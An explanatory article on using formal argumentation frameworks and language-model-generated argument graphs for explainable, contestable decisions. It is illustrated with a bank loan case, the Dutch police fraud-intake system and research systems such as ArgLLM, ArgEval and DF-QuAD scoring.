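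Adding the signed orders as a second argument for lending makes no difference, because the argument for refusal attacks it too and the grounded extension stays empty. Adding ten more good reasons to lend wouldn't change the result either, nor would changing the fall in revenue from 30% to 3%, if the bank still counted it as a reason to refuse. Dung defined other semantics that identify each defensible position separately, but here they would produce one set for lending and another for refusing, so the loan officer would learn nothing new.

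An empty result, meaning no recommendation, is sensible when a mistake would be serious and a person can investigate further. But the bank eventually has to decide, and most of its difficult cases will probably involve good reasons on both sides.

One remedy is to rank the arguments and let only the stronger of two conflicting arguments attack the other. Han and colleagues do this with pieces of evidence, using a model's credibility scores to set the direction of each attack. This breaks the tie, but an argument scoring 0.51 then defeats one scoring 0.50 just as completely as one scoring 0.9 defeats one scoring 0.1. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) instead keeps the numbers throughout. It gives each argument a starting score, which its supporters raise and its attackers lower.

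Han and colleagues compared the two approaches on 2,186 questions about debates, such as which side won. A method that calculated the answer from weighted arguments was right 78.4% of the time. A language model given the same arguments, with credibility scores and labels showing which were in the grounded extension, was right 75.4% of the time. The difference cannot be due entirely to the weights on the arguments, because the weighted method began with another model's direct estimate of the answer. With a neutral starting point, it was right only 74.8% of the time.

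Their fact-checking results are more mixed. With ten retrieved passages per question, the grounded extension contained every passage in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, so in those cases it didn't separate good evidence from bad. Yet on CONFACT, one of the three datasets, the approach based on grounded labels scored 80.3%, against 69.5% for the weighted one. All-or-nothing acceptance may work well when one source discredits another, and less well when the reasons are all sound and the question is how much each one matters, as is mostly the case in lending.

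### Rule-based systems

A Dung framework records that B attacks A but not which part of A is at fault. Rule-based systems keep that information by building each argument from facts and rules, then deriving the attacks from conflicts between them. One of the best known is ASPIC+, which uses strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeasible rules, which usually hold but may fail in a particular case. The revenue argument might use two defeasible rules:

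1. If a firm's revenue has fallen sharply, repayment is doubtful.
2. If repayment is doubtful, the bank should refuse.

The firm can attack this argument in three ways. It can deny the fact by showing that the revenue figure belongs to another company. It can use a rebuttal, arguing for the opposite conclusion, for instance that repayment is likely because signed orders cover the instalments. Or it can use an undercutter, accepting the fact and the general rule but arguing that the rule doesn't apply here because the firm closed a loss-making shop. These names are not standard across systems. Vassiliades and colleagues, describing another formal approach, use "undercut" for an attack on a premise.

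Assumption-based argumentation uses only strict rules and handles exceptions by putting the uncertainty into explicit assumptions. The first rule might become "If revenue has fallen sharply and nothing unusual explains the fall, repayment is doubtful." The second condition is an assumption, which holds until someone shows the contrary. The firm can do so with evidence about the shop. Every uncertain point appears as an assumption that challengers can look up and attack. But whoever writes the rule must think of the assumption first.

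Both systems produce arguments and attacks that a semantics such as Dung's can evaluate. In her Utrecht University doctoral thesis, *Arguing with incomplete information* (2025), Daphne Odekerken chose ASPIC+ for work with the Dutch police. One reason was that defeasible rules suit legal reasoning, where most rules have exceptions.

### The Dutch police's fraud intake

The Dutch police receive tens of thousands of reports of online trade fraud each year, many from people who paid for something that never arrived. The old web form often failed to collect the facts that matter legally, so analysts had to contact people again. Since September 2019, the police website has used a system that prompts people for missing facts and then recommends whether to file a report. Odekerken helped develop it.

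The person describes what happened in their own words. The software searches the text for patterns that indicate relevant facts, such as a payment, and the person corrects any mistakes. The software then uses 43 rules to build arguments for and against seven possible outcomes, including accepting the report, passing it to a human expert and treating it as a civil matter. The main rule comes from the article of the Dutch Criminal Code that defines fraud, and other rules connect the article's legal terms to questions an ordinary person can answer.

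The system then tests whether any further information could change the conclusion. Odekerken calls a conclusion stable if it has the same status however the missing facts turn out. Suppose Ann reports that she has waited three months for a product. She has not yet said whether she paid, and her answer could change the conclusion, so the conclusion is not stable. If she says she did not pay, nothing else she says could establish that she was the victim of a completed fraud, so the conclusion is stable and the system can stop asking about it.

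The rules involve 15 facts that the system can ask about, each of which may be true, false or unknown. That makes more than 14 million combinations, or about 5.4 million after excluding those containing contradictions. The system uses a fast approximate test to check whether the conclusion is stable, instead of going through every combination. The test took 1.7 milliseconds on average in Odekerken's trials. If the conclusion isn't stable, a second procedure finds the questions whose answers could help settle it, and the system asks the one with the highest priority.

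A bank could use the same test when a firm disputes a refusal. If a document the firm could still send would change the result under the bank's rules, the bank could tell the firm which one. If no document would, the bank should say so, and the firm would know that it has to challenge the rules themselves.

People reporting a fraud can correct the facts and see reasons for the advice, but they cannot dispute the rules through the system. According to *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, they can still file a report whatever the system advises, and the police process every report.

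People had used the system more than 300,000 times by the time of Odekerken's thesis. It is a rare example of formal argumentation in everyday public use. Its advice agrees with the analysts' decisions in around 85% of submitted reports, and the analysts typically decide independently of it. Some disagreements arise because the analysts have later information, such as an investigation's finding that a web shop is fraudulent.

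The 85% figure covers only reports that people submitted, so it leaves out cases where the system wrongly advised someone against filing and they gave up. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the analysts accept reports. If they accept most reports, a system that always advised filing would also agree with them most of the time.

The rules supporting a finding of fraud were fairly easy to write, but the counterarguments were much harder. For example, police policy is that a person should wait at least five days after the promised delivery date before reporting fraud. When the police extended the system to cover attempted fraud, where the buyer realises in time and does not pay, the experts struggled to say whether the waiting rule should still count against a report. People without training in logic found it hard to predict how an attack on one argument would affect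 the others. The developers eventually built a tool to display these effects, and they tested draft rules on example cases.

This work took years, covered one type of crime, and started from a legal definition. The police had no such definition for a related task, deciding which web shops are fraudulent. Odekerken's team used rules to establish the facts about a shop, then compared it with shops that analysts had already judged. If a new shop looks at least as bad on every factor as one that analysts judged fraudulent, the system advises that it is fraudulent too. If no earlier case determines the answer, the system leaves the shop undecided.

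Lending resembles the web-shop task more than the fraud intake, because it relies heavily on the experience of the people who decide. A bank could adopt a similar rule and lend to any firm that is at least as strong in every respect as an earlier firm that received a loan. The invented firm, with its good payment record and bad year, might have no such precedent. The bank would then have to find the arguments for and against each option another way.

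## Drawing the arguments for and against each option out of a model

In seconds, a language model can write arguments for and against approving a loan, without precedents or a rulebook. Several systems turn such arguments into a graph. They differ mainly in where the arguments come from, and this affects which reasons a graph is likely to miss and which errors a person can catch.

### One supporter and one attacker

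*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the simplest systems, the ArgLLM, which is designed to judge whether a claim is true. It uses two separate prompts to have a model write one short argument for the claim and one against it. Each prompt includes an instruction to answer "N/A" if the model has no valid and convincing argument. The claim and the two arguments form a graph of depth one. For depth two, the system treats each argument as a claim and repeats the prompts, which adds four arguments.

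A separate prompt gives the model an argument and the statement it supports or attacks, and the model rates how compelling the argument is from 0% to 100%. This rating is the argument's base score, and it has to cover both whether the argument is true and how relevant it is to the statement. The original claim's base score is either a neutral 0.5 or a rating from the model.

The group tested the method only on true-or-false claims but notes that it extends to several options if a graph is built for each. In the loan case, the graph for the full loan might have the firm's on-time payments as its supporter and the fall in revenue as its attacker. The signed orders would then have no place at the top level. They could still appear one level down, as a reply to the revenue argument, or the model might leave them out entirely.

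The three graphs would also be independent of each other. If the fall in revenue appeared in the graph for the full loan but not in the one for half the loan, this could reflect a real difference between the options or just what the model happened to write each time.

The bank could put the firm's file in the prompt, but general claims, such as how often falling revenue leads to missed payments, would come from the model's training, with no source for anyone to check. *ArgLLM-App* (2026), a later version of the system with a user interface, lets people upload trusted documents to inform the arguments.

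### Arguments from retrieved documents

*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses passages from documents as the arguments. The system searches a collection for the five or ten passages most relevant to a claim. A model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant, and the system discards the irrelevant ones. The model is then given the remaining passages together and lists which pairs support or contradict each other. Every passage starts with a base score of 0.5.

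In the group's example, the claim is that coffee improves cognitive performance. Two passages report that coffee or caffeine improves attention, and a third reports that caffeine does not improve reaction time. Two others, about Alzheimer's disease and antioxidants, are discarded as irrelevant.

The links between passages made the system more accurate in the group's tests, especially on a collection of political claims with misleading evidence. The links also made it more sensitive to the wording of the prompts, probably because the model had more labels to get right.

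Since each argument is a passage from a real document, the model can't invent one, but it can mislabel one. A passage may also contain arguments on both sides, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. If the firm's annual report attributes the 30% fall in revenue to the closure of a loss-making shop, that passage contains both the reason against lending and the reply to it, but the system must give it a single label. If the model labels every passage irrelevant, the system prompts the model for a direct answer, which isn't based on a graph.

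### Reusable arguments from guidelines

ArgLLM and ArgRAG build a new graph for every case, whereas ArgEval writes its arguments once and reuses them. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

The researchers began with four clinical guidelines, which they reduced to 67 relevant passages. They used a model to extract a list of 179 treatments from these, each linked to the passages that mention it. They kept only single treatments mentioned in at least three of the guidelines, which left nine. A cancer specialist confirmed that the list covered the most commonly considered single treatments.

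For each treatment, the system then works through three steps:

1. A model reads the relevant passages and writes arguments for and against the treatment. It adds a note in plain language on when each argument applies.
2. The model gives each argument a base score.
3. The model turns each note into a formal condition that a program can test.

The researchers could also give the model an argument scheme, which they developed with a specialist. In simplified wording, it reads:

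| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| General premise | If a treatment brings a net medical benefit and compares well with the alternatives it rules out, doctors should recommend it |
| Particular premise | For this patient, the benefits outweigh the risks |
| Particular premise | For this patient, the treatment is at least as good as the alternatives it rules out |
| Critical question 1 | Is the patient free of any contraindications? |
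| Critical question 2 | Do the guidelines provide evidence of a net benefit for this patient? |
| Critical question 3 | Is it true that no incompatible alternative offers a better balance of benefit and risk? |

The questions direct the model to places where a good objection might exist. One of the resulting arguments against surgery has this condition, simplified here from the original code:

`eloquent_structure_involvement = true OR kps ≤ 49`

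The argument applies if the tumour involves an "eloquent" part of the brain, one that controls a function such as speech or movement. It also applies if the patient scores 49 or less on the 0-to-100 Karnofsky scale, which measures how well someone manages daily life.

For each patient, a model reads the case description and fills in the values that the conditions refer to. A program then removes every argument whose condition fails and any replies attached to it. The remaining arguments form the patient's graph for that treatment.

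A bank could build the same thing from its lending policy. An argument against the full loan might apply whenever revenue has fallen by more than 20%. The bank's experts could review every argument before the first firm applied, which isn't possible when a model writes new ones for each case. The model would also generate less text. Across 360 invented patients, ArgEval generated at most 2.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while a version of ArgLLM adapted to the same task generated at least about 20 million.

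A mistake in a reusable argument, however, affects every later case in which the argument applies. Dejl and colleagues think this is probably why ArgEval's results varied so much with its settings. With one of the two models they tried, the share of ArgEval's treatment scores that agreed with labels based on a specialist's rules ranged from 44% to 85%. The argument scheme raised this share in six of eight comparisons and lowered it in two, in one case from 85% to 70%. A scheme seems worth trying, but a bank would have to test it on its own cases.

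### Several agents and several speakers

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a question to several AI agents acting as experts. Each agent proposes an answer, and then they add arguments for and against the proposals. The system builds a separate graph for each answer, and a coordinating model provides the base scores.

Here the agents propose the options, so one of them might suggest the smaller loan against signed orders, which the bank's list leaves out. But in the main tests all the agents ran on the same model, so they probably shared many blind spots.

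Qnt-Arg, the weighted method that Han and colleagues tested on debates, creates one agent for each person who spoke. Each agent reads the whole transcript, including its own speaker's contributions in order, then writes one argument from that person's viewpoint and states whether it supports or attacks the proposed answer. At the next level, each agent writes one supporting and one attacking argument, and chooses which of the existing arguments each one targets. With three speakers, the graph has ten items, including the proposed answer.

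This suits a dispute already under way. If the firm has objected to a refusal and a loan officer has replied, the system could start from what they wrote. But the agents may add reasons from the model's own knowledge, so the bank shouldn't treat the arguments of the firm's agent as a record of what the firm argued.

Han and colleagues' results suggest that the way a system obtains its arguments affects its accuracy. With a neutral starting score and the same kind of scoring, graphs built from the speakers gave the right answer 72.4% of the time, against 64.6% for ArgLLM graphs. The speaker graphs were larger in most cases, which may account for some of the difference. Asking the model directly was more accurate than either, at 74.4%.

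| System | Source of the arguments | Source of the options | Likely gap in the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM | The model's knowledge and any file in the prompt | The bank | The signed orders, if the payment record takes the only supporting place |
| ArgRAG | Retrieved passages | The bank | Anything that no document mentions |
| ArgEval | The bank's lending policy | The same policy | Circumstances that the policy's authors did not foresee |
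| ARGORA | Agents playing experts | The agents | Whatever the underlying model tends to overlook |
| Qnt-Arg | The viewpoints of people in the dispute | The bank | The interests of anyone who took no part, such as the guarantor |

### How generated graphs go wrong

**A decisive reason is missing.** This is the hardest error to spot, because a graph without the signed orders looks as complete as one with them. Someone can find it only by comparing the graph with the file, a second graph or their own knowledge.

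Using more agents may help. Jin and colleagues gave ARGORA a fabricated report of a ransomware attack containing four kinds of inconsistency. Three agents running a fairly small model found all four, while the same model working alone found none. This was a single report, so it is weak evidence that several agents generally find more.

A system can also lose a reason after finding it. ArgEval correctly listed the contraindications to surgery in its general graph. But for a patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, it failed to infer that they applied, so the program removed the argument against surgery and the system ranked surgery too high. Nothing in that patient's graph would have shown that the argument ever existed. A bank using this approach should show its officers which arguments the program removed and why.

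If a system always asks for an argument against, it will get one even for a nearly perfect application, and a reader may think the case is closer than it is. Freedman and colleagues illustrate their method with the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The attacking argument begins "Without access to precise historical records", which sounds more like an admission of ignorance than a reason to think the claim false. The model still gave it a base score of 0.70.

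Allowing the model to answer "N/A" is meant to prevent this. The group also tried a prompt telling the model to act as a professional debater, who argues even against its own beliefs and declines only if truly unable to argue. With one scoring prompt, this version was less accurate than the one the group finally chose (64.6% against 67.5%), but with another it was slightly more accurate (66.0% against 64.7%). The pilot results therefore don't show whether pressing a model for objections leads to worse decisions.

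You can usually recognize a hollow objection by how general it is. "Small firms can fail unexpectedly" applies to every small firm that seeks a loan, so it gives no reason to treat this applicant differently.

A model may present the same fact as two separate arguments against a firm, for example that its revenue fell by 30% and that its sales have weakened sharply. Under one common rule for combining arguments, two such arguments with a strength of 0.6 each have a combined strength of 0.84, so rewording the fact makes the case against the firm much stronger.

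ArgEval recommended a longer course of radiotherapy to an elderly patient for whom a shorter one was more suitable. Two arguments correctly favoured the shorter course, but four arguments that the longer course generally suits patients in good condition outweighed them. If those four largely repeated one point, the system gave that point too much weight.

ArgRAG could make the problem worse, because passages that agree also strengthen each other. Two news stories based on the same press release would support both the claim and each other.

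ARGORA has a filter for repeated arguments. It converts each argument into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and rejects a new argument if its list is too close to that of an argument at the level above or another argument attached to the same point. This should catch paraphrases. It is less likely to catch two arguments that rely on the same fact but describe different consequences, such as "revenue fell by 30%" and "the firm has less cash to cover its instalments". To find that overlap, a person has to trace both back to the same line in the accounts.

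**The source does not exist, or does not support the argument.** A model can attribute a statement to a document that doesn't contain it. If the system requires an exact quotation for every factual argument, a program can search the document and reject any quotation it can't find. But a real quotation may still come from the wrong company's accounts, or mean something different in context.

ArgEval is only partly protected against this. It records which guideline passages mention each treatment, but its definition of a graph does not link each argument to the passage it came from. A doctor who doubted an argument might have to search every passage that mentions the treatment.

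**A link does not hold.** The conclusion may not follow even if the statement is true and the source is real. For instance, the firm's on-time payments on a small loan are fairly weak evidence that it can repay a much larger one. Freedman and colleagues show an ArgLLM rejecting a true claim because the model gave a fallacious attacking argument a base score of 0.9. Lowering the score to 0.5 corrected the answer.

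A high score for such an argument is hard to interpret if one number covers both truth and relevance. Qnt-Arg scores the two separately, so a challenger can accept a fact and dispute only its relevance to the decision. Separate scores also appear to improve accuracy, which fell by 1.7 percentage points when the scores were merged.

### Checking a graph in layers

Developers usually check generated graphs by asking another model to review them. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, argue that this uses an expensive and unreliable tool for work that a simple program could do perfectly. They propose applying checks in order of cost:

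1. A program checks the form of every graph. It looks for missing entries, duplicate labels, links that lead nowhere, arguments that support themselves in a circle, and text that does not appear in the source.
2. A solver translates each graph that passes into ASPIC+ and computes which arguments stand. It blocks a graph it can't evaluate, and flags one whose main claim is defeated or undecided.
3. A model reviews what remains, such as whether the graph matches the meaning of the text. If the system is uncertain, several models debate the point.
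4. A person decides whatever the debate leaves open.

To test part of this, the researchers took 112 short texts for which people had already drawn argument graphs, so they knew the correct structure. They then made 404 faulty copies of these graphs, each with one deliberate defect. A model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reviewed every faulty copy and every correct graph three times.

| Injected defect | Faulty graphs | Model caught it at least once | Model caught it all three times |
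|---|---|---|---|
| A required entry is missing | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Two items have the same label | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| A link leads to an item that does not exist | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| Arguments support each other in a circle | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The model was very good at finding defects, but it wrongly reported defects in 11 of the 112 correct graphs. It did this more often when a graph contained an exception, because it sometimes treated a statement that blocks an argument as one that supports it. This would be a serious weakness in lending, where exceptions such as the closed shop matter a great deal. On 6% of the correct graphs, the model gave different verdicts when it was given the same graph again. It typically took nearly three seconds per graph, compared with about a millisecond for the program.

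The program caught every defect and raised no false alarms, but only because the researchers chose defects that its rules cover. The graphs were also small, with three to ten items, and the researchers note that in other work models have done worse on larger graphs. They did not test the solver, the debates or the human stage.

More importantly, none of the four defects resembles a missing reason, an empty objection or a fact counted twice. The results are a good reason to give the bookkeeping to a program, but they don't show how well a model reviewer would catch the errors most likely to lose the firm its loan.

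A second experiment found an error that neither the program nor the reviewer could catch. The researchers had the same model add details to the correct graphs, including the name of the argument scheme behind each argument. They told it to use Walton's schemes but did not give it a list of permitted names. In 24 of the 112 graphs, the model named at least one scheme that does not exist, such as "undercutter_argument". Where they had listed the permitted values, for example for the type of statement, the model used only those values. A bank should therefore list the permitted values wherever it can, so that a program can enforce them.

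### A checklist for the loan case

The bank could run the checks below on the firm's graphs before computing a recommendation, starting with those that take the least work. A second model can flag possible problems at the later stages, but the loan officer should decide whether they are real.

| Check | In the loan case | Who or what checks |
|---|---|---|
| Every link joins two items that exist, and no support runs in a circle | The reply about the closed shop points to the revenue argument | Program |
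| Every quotation appears in the file | "Revenue fell by 30%" matches a line in the accounts | Program |
| The system treats missing information as unknown | A file that doesn't mention a guarantor is not evidence that the firm has none | Program |
| The semantics gives a result for every option | The full loan, half the loan and refusal each receive a final strength | Solver |
| Every important fact in the file appears in the graph | The payment record, the signed orders and the fall in revenue are all there | Second model, then officer |
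| The system considers each fact for every option | The fall in revenue counts against half the loan too, though the guarantee may weaken it | Second model, then officer |
| No fact counts twice | "Revenue fell by 30%" and "sales have weakened sharply" become one argument | Second model, then officer |
| Each objection is specific to this firm | The officer removes "small firms can fail unexpectedly" | Second model, then officer |
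| Each source supports its argument | The accounts belong to this firm and not to one with a similar name | Officer |
| Each conclusion follows from its reason | The earlier loans were large enough for the payment record to say something about this one | Officer |
| Nothing important lies outside the file | The officer asks the firm why revenue fell and whether a smaller loan against its orders would be enough | Officer and firm |

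## Computing a recommendation from the arguments

Once the bank has checked the firm's graphs, it can compute a recommendation from them. The calculation is short enough to do by hand, and anyone who repeats it with the same numbers will get the same answer. The numbers are the weak point, because they usually come from a language model.

### The DF-QuAD rule

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) has four parts:

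- a set of arguments, including the option or claim under assessment, which forms the root of the graph
- a set of attack links, each running from one argument to another
- a set of support links of the same kind (no link can be both an attack and a support)
- a base score from 0 to 1 for every argument

A semantics then gives each argument a final strength, also from 0 to 1. An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score.

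ArgLLM, ArgEval and Qnt-Arg all use a semantics called DF-QuAD. Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, designed it for discussions recorded as issues, positions and arguments, such as those of engineering teams. An older rule sometimes produced sudden jumps. An option with very strong attackers and no supporters could have a strength of 0, and one very weak supporter could then lift it to a fairly high value. DF-QuAD removes these jumps. To find the strength of an argument with base score `b`, it takes three steps:

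1. Combine the strengths of the attackers: `A = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …`, or 0 if there are none.
2. Combine the strengths of the supporters in the same way to get `S`.
3. If `S` is larger, the final strength is `b + (1 − b) × (S − A)`. If `A` is larger, it is `b − b × (A − S)`. If they are equal, it stays at `b`.

In the first two steps, each argument closes part of the remaining gap to 1. A supporter with strength 0.5 closes half the gap, and a second supporter with strength 0.4 closes 40% of what is left, which brings the total to 0.7. The third step moves the base score towards 1 if the supporters are stronger in total, or towards 0 if the attackers are, and it moves the score further when the difference is larger.

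When arguments have their own attackers and supporters, the calculation starts at the bottom of the graph. Rago and colleagues give the example of choosing between automatic and user-controlled ventilation in a building, where every base score is 0.5. Two arguments support automatic control: it saves energy, and elderly occupants need simple settings. Three arguments attack the second: user controls are fairly simple anyway, elderly occupants who struggle will probably have carers, and the building is meant for young professionals. The three attackers have a combined strength of 0.875 and reduce the score of the argument about elderly occupants from 0.5 to about 0.06, so it adds almost nothing to the support from the energy saving. Automatic control ends at 0.77. User control has one supporter and one attacker of equal strength, so it stays at 0.5. The older rule gives the same results here,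 because the jumps arise only in more extreme cases.

### The loan case

Suppose a model has scored the firm's arguments as shown below. Every option starts at 0.5, so none has a head start.

| Option | Supporters | Attackers | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | On-time payments (0.5), signed orders (0.4) | Fall in revenue (0.8) | 0.45 |
| Half the loan with a guarantee | The guarantor would cover missed payments (0.6) | Fall in revenue (0.3) | 0.65 |
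| Refusal | Fall in revenue (0.8) | On-time payments (0.5), signed orders (0.4) | 0.55 |

For the full loan, the two supporters combine to `1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7`. The attacker's strength is 0.8, so the attack is stronger by 0.1 and the result is `0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45`. For half the loan, support is stronger by 0.3, which gives `0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65`. Refusal has the same arguments as the full loan with their roles reversed, so its result is `0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55`. The system recommends half the loan with a guarantee.

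The 0.65 for half a loan is useful mainly for comparison with the scores of the other two options, and only if the model scored all three graphs on the same scale. It does not mean that half a loan has a 65% chance of being the right decision.

The graph for half the loan leaves out the payment record and the orders, which also support that option. Adding them at the same scores would raise its strength to 0.79, so the omission doesn't affect the recommendation here. The scores for the fall in revenue matter more. If the fall counted for only 0.3 against the full loan, as it does against half, the full loan would reach 0.70 and exceed the 0.65 in the table. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on the model scoring a bad year as much less important when there is a guarantee.

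DF-QuAD also allows many weak arguments to outweigh a strong one. Eight reasons to lend, each with a strength of 0.2, combine to 0.83, slightly more than the strength of the fall in revenue. DF-QuAD combines them using the formula for the chance of at least one of several independent events, which is reasonable only if the eight reasons are separate.

### Quadratic energy

ArgRAG uses a different rule, quadratic energy, which the computer scientist Nico Potyka published in 2018. It adds up the strengths on each side and takes the difference:

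`E = sum of supporters − sum of attackers`

It then converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1:

`h = E² / (1 + E²)`

The final strength is `b + (1 − b) × h` if `E` is positive and `b − b × h` if `E` is negative.

| Option | `E` | Quadratic energy | DF-QuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.45 |
| Half the loan with a guarantee | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.541 | 0.65 |
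| Refusal | 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 | 0.495 | 0.55 |

Lending half the loan ranks first under both rules, but the second choice differs. Refusal ranks second under DF-QuAD, because the two reasons to lend are together slightly weaker than the reason to refuse. Under quadratic energy they are slightly stronger, so the full loan ranks second. If the guarantor withdrew, the bank would refuse the firm under DF-QuAD and lend it the full amount under quadratic energy, with the same arguments and scores.

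Neither rule is obviously correct. Under DF-QuAD, once the arguments on one side reach a combined strength of 1, further arguments on that side have no effect. Freedman and colleagues prove that raising a supporter's base score under DF-QuAD never lowers the strength of the claim, and they note that quadratic energy meets a stricter version of this condition, which requires the strength to rise. This favours quadratic energy, because a firm that adds a good argument and sees no change will reasonably feel ignored. However, DF-QuAD is easier to work out by hand, and it gives strengths that are further apart when the two sides are close.

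On average, the choice of rule seems to matter little for accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found only minor differences between DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and a third rule. But the choice can still matter in individual cases like this one, so the bank should choose its rule before it sees any applications.

Quadratic energy also has a version for graphs that contain loops. In ArgRAG, two passages that agree support each other, so neither one's strength can be computed first. *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* (2018) treats the strengths as the state of a system that changes over time. Every argument starts at its base score, and a program adjusts all the strengths in small steps until they settle, though it isn't certain that they will. Wang and Shen, in *Convergent Semantics for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation*, point out that existing rules cover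 only graphs without loops and some special cases of graphs with loops, and they propose a more general rule. A bank can avoid the problem by not allowing loops.

### Where the base scores come from

Most of these systems get their base scores by prompting a model for a number. ArgLLM's rating prompt includes an instruction to choose a moderate value when uncertain.

Researchers have developed more elaborate ways to measure a model's confidence. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, tried three of them in ArgLLM. In each method, the model writes ten versions of an argument and a program measures how well they agree, on the theory that an unsure model will write something different each time. Semantic entropy groups versions with the same meaning and measures how widely the model's probabilities spread across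 the groups. Eccentricity uses a second model to judge how far the versions imply one another. LUQ (long-text uncertainty quantification) also accounts for contradictions between them.

The group ran these methods and the simple request for a number on three sets of 500 true-or-false claims, with three fairly small models and four versions of ArgLLM. That made 36 set-ups, but semantic entropy could be used in only 24 of them because it requires access to a model's internal probabilities.

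| Source of the base scores | Most accurate in | Best Brier score in |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for a number | 25 of 36 set-ups | 18 of 36 |
| LUQ | 10 of 36 | 9 of 36 |
| Semantic entropy | 1 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| Eccentricity | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

(Two methods tied for the highest accuracy in one set-up.)

Asking for a number was never significantly less accurate than the best method. It led the next-best method by as much as nearly 15 percentage points, and when it trailed, the gap was always under 3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that agreement between versions is harder to measure in long, contentious texts. A simpler reason may also be that agreement doesn't measure how much a point matters, since a model could write "revenue fell by 30%" in all ten versions just because the figure is in the file.

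The comparison was somewhat unfair to the three elaborate methods because the researchers had to convert those methods' raw results to a scale from 0 to 1, which they think probably made the results worse. They also ran each set-up only once.

The best of the four methods may still be poor. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the truth, so lower is better, and a system that always gave 0.5 would score 0.25. When the base scores came from asking a model for a number, ArgLLM's final strengths had Brier scores between 0.135 and 0.353. In 11 of the 36 set-ups, they scored worse than 0.25. All 11 used the two smaller open models and none used GPT-4o mini, so a better model may largely solve this problem.

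These tests also assess the base scores only indirectly, by whether the final answer was right, so they can't show whether 0.8 is the correct score for a 30% fall in revenue. A bank with good records could compare the model's scores with what happened to earlier borrowers, which would give the firm some basis for contesting a score.

There are a few other ways to set an argument's strength. Zhu and colleagues found that ArgRAG's uniform score of 0.5 worked better than the search engine's relevance scores, probably because a passage can closely match a claim without being reliable. In later tests by Han and colleagues, scores from a model did slightly better than the uniform 0.5 in all six comparisons. In *ART*, a method described on the research site of the US bank Capital One, a judge model compares arguments two at a time, as in a tournament, and the results determine their strengths. This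 might suit a dispute better, since people can argue with "the fall in revenue matters more than the payment record" more easily than with "0.8".

Qnt-Arg uses its separate relevance score as a weight on the link and multiplies the argument's strength by that weight. For example, the model might give the payment record a base score of 1.0, because the payments were certainly on time, and a weight of 0.5, because the earlier loans were small. The argument would then contribute 0.5 to the full loan, as it does in the table.

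### The starting score of the option itself

The option at the root of the graph needs a base score too. A system can use a neutral 0.5, as in the loan case, or have a model rate the option before considering the arguments.

The second method adds an unexplained opinion to the calculation. If the model gave the full loan a starting score of 0.9, the same three arguments would produce 0.81 instead of 0.45, and the full loan would win easily. Neither the firm nor the loan officer could tell from the graph why the model chose 0.9, so they could dispute the score but would have no stated reason to attack.

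A model's opinion can still be accurate, and much of these systems' accuracy comes from it. This makes their results hard to interpret, because a system can score well even when its arguments contribute very little.

### Accuracy on true-or-false claims

Freedman and colleagues compared ArgLLM with direct questions and with chain-of-thought prompting. They used claims based on common misconceptions, questions that take several steps to answer, and medical exam questions. Half the claims in each set were true, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the results for the two strongest models, with a range where ArgLLM's two depths gave different results.

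| Model and claims | Direct answer | Chain of thought | ArgLLM, neutral start | ArgLLM, model's estimate as start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 74–78% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, several steps | 77% | 75% | 66–67% | 74–75% |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 74% | 72% | 62–65% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medical | 85% | 85% | 74–76% | 80–83% |

The group concludes that ArgLLM performs about as well as chain-of-thought prompting. That conclusion is fair for the versions that start from the model's own estimate. In 6 of the 22 combinations of model and claims, the best version of ArgLLM beat all three methods it was compared with. ArgLLM did much worse with a neutral start, where the better of the two depths beat a direct answer in only 2 of the 22 combinations and tied in another 2.

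The researchers suggest that even powerful models may be poor at writing and scoring arguments without special training. The models they used are now old, so the later comparison is more informative.

### The November 2026 comparison

Han and colleagues ran their debate tests on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The 2,186 questions came from six collections and included whether a reply changed someone's mind in an online discussion, which side won a formal debate, whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case, and what Wikipedia's editors did with an article proposed for deletion.

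| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 74.38% |
| Chain of thought | 75.62% |
| Majority of five answers | 76.44% |
| Direct answer from a decision model | 76.99% |
| ArgLLM, depth one | 65.69% |
| ArgLLM, depth two | 64.64% |
| Qnt-Arg, depth two | 78.41% |
| Qnt-Arg with a neutral starting score | 74.75% |
| A model reads Qnt-Arg's graph and decides, in place of the formula | 75.07% |

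ArgLLM did clearly worse than a direct answer, and the extra arguments at depth two didn't help. The comparison is slightly unfair to ArgLLM, because Han and colleagues ran it only with a neutral start, which was its weaker form in the original tests.

Qnt-Arg had the best result, four points above the direct answer, but it started from another model's estimate of the answer. This was a decision model, which scores a list of possible answers instead of writing text. That model was right 76.99% of the time on its own, so the arguments added only 1.4 points. With a neutral start, Qnt-Arg got about eight more of the 2,186 questions right than the direct answer did. That difference is too small to count as an improvement, but the result suggests that a system can take its answer entirely from stated arguments without losing accuracy, at least when the arguments come from a real debate.

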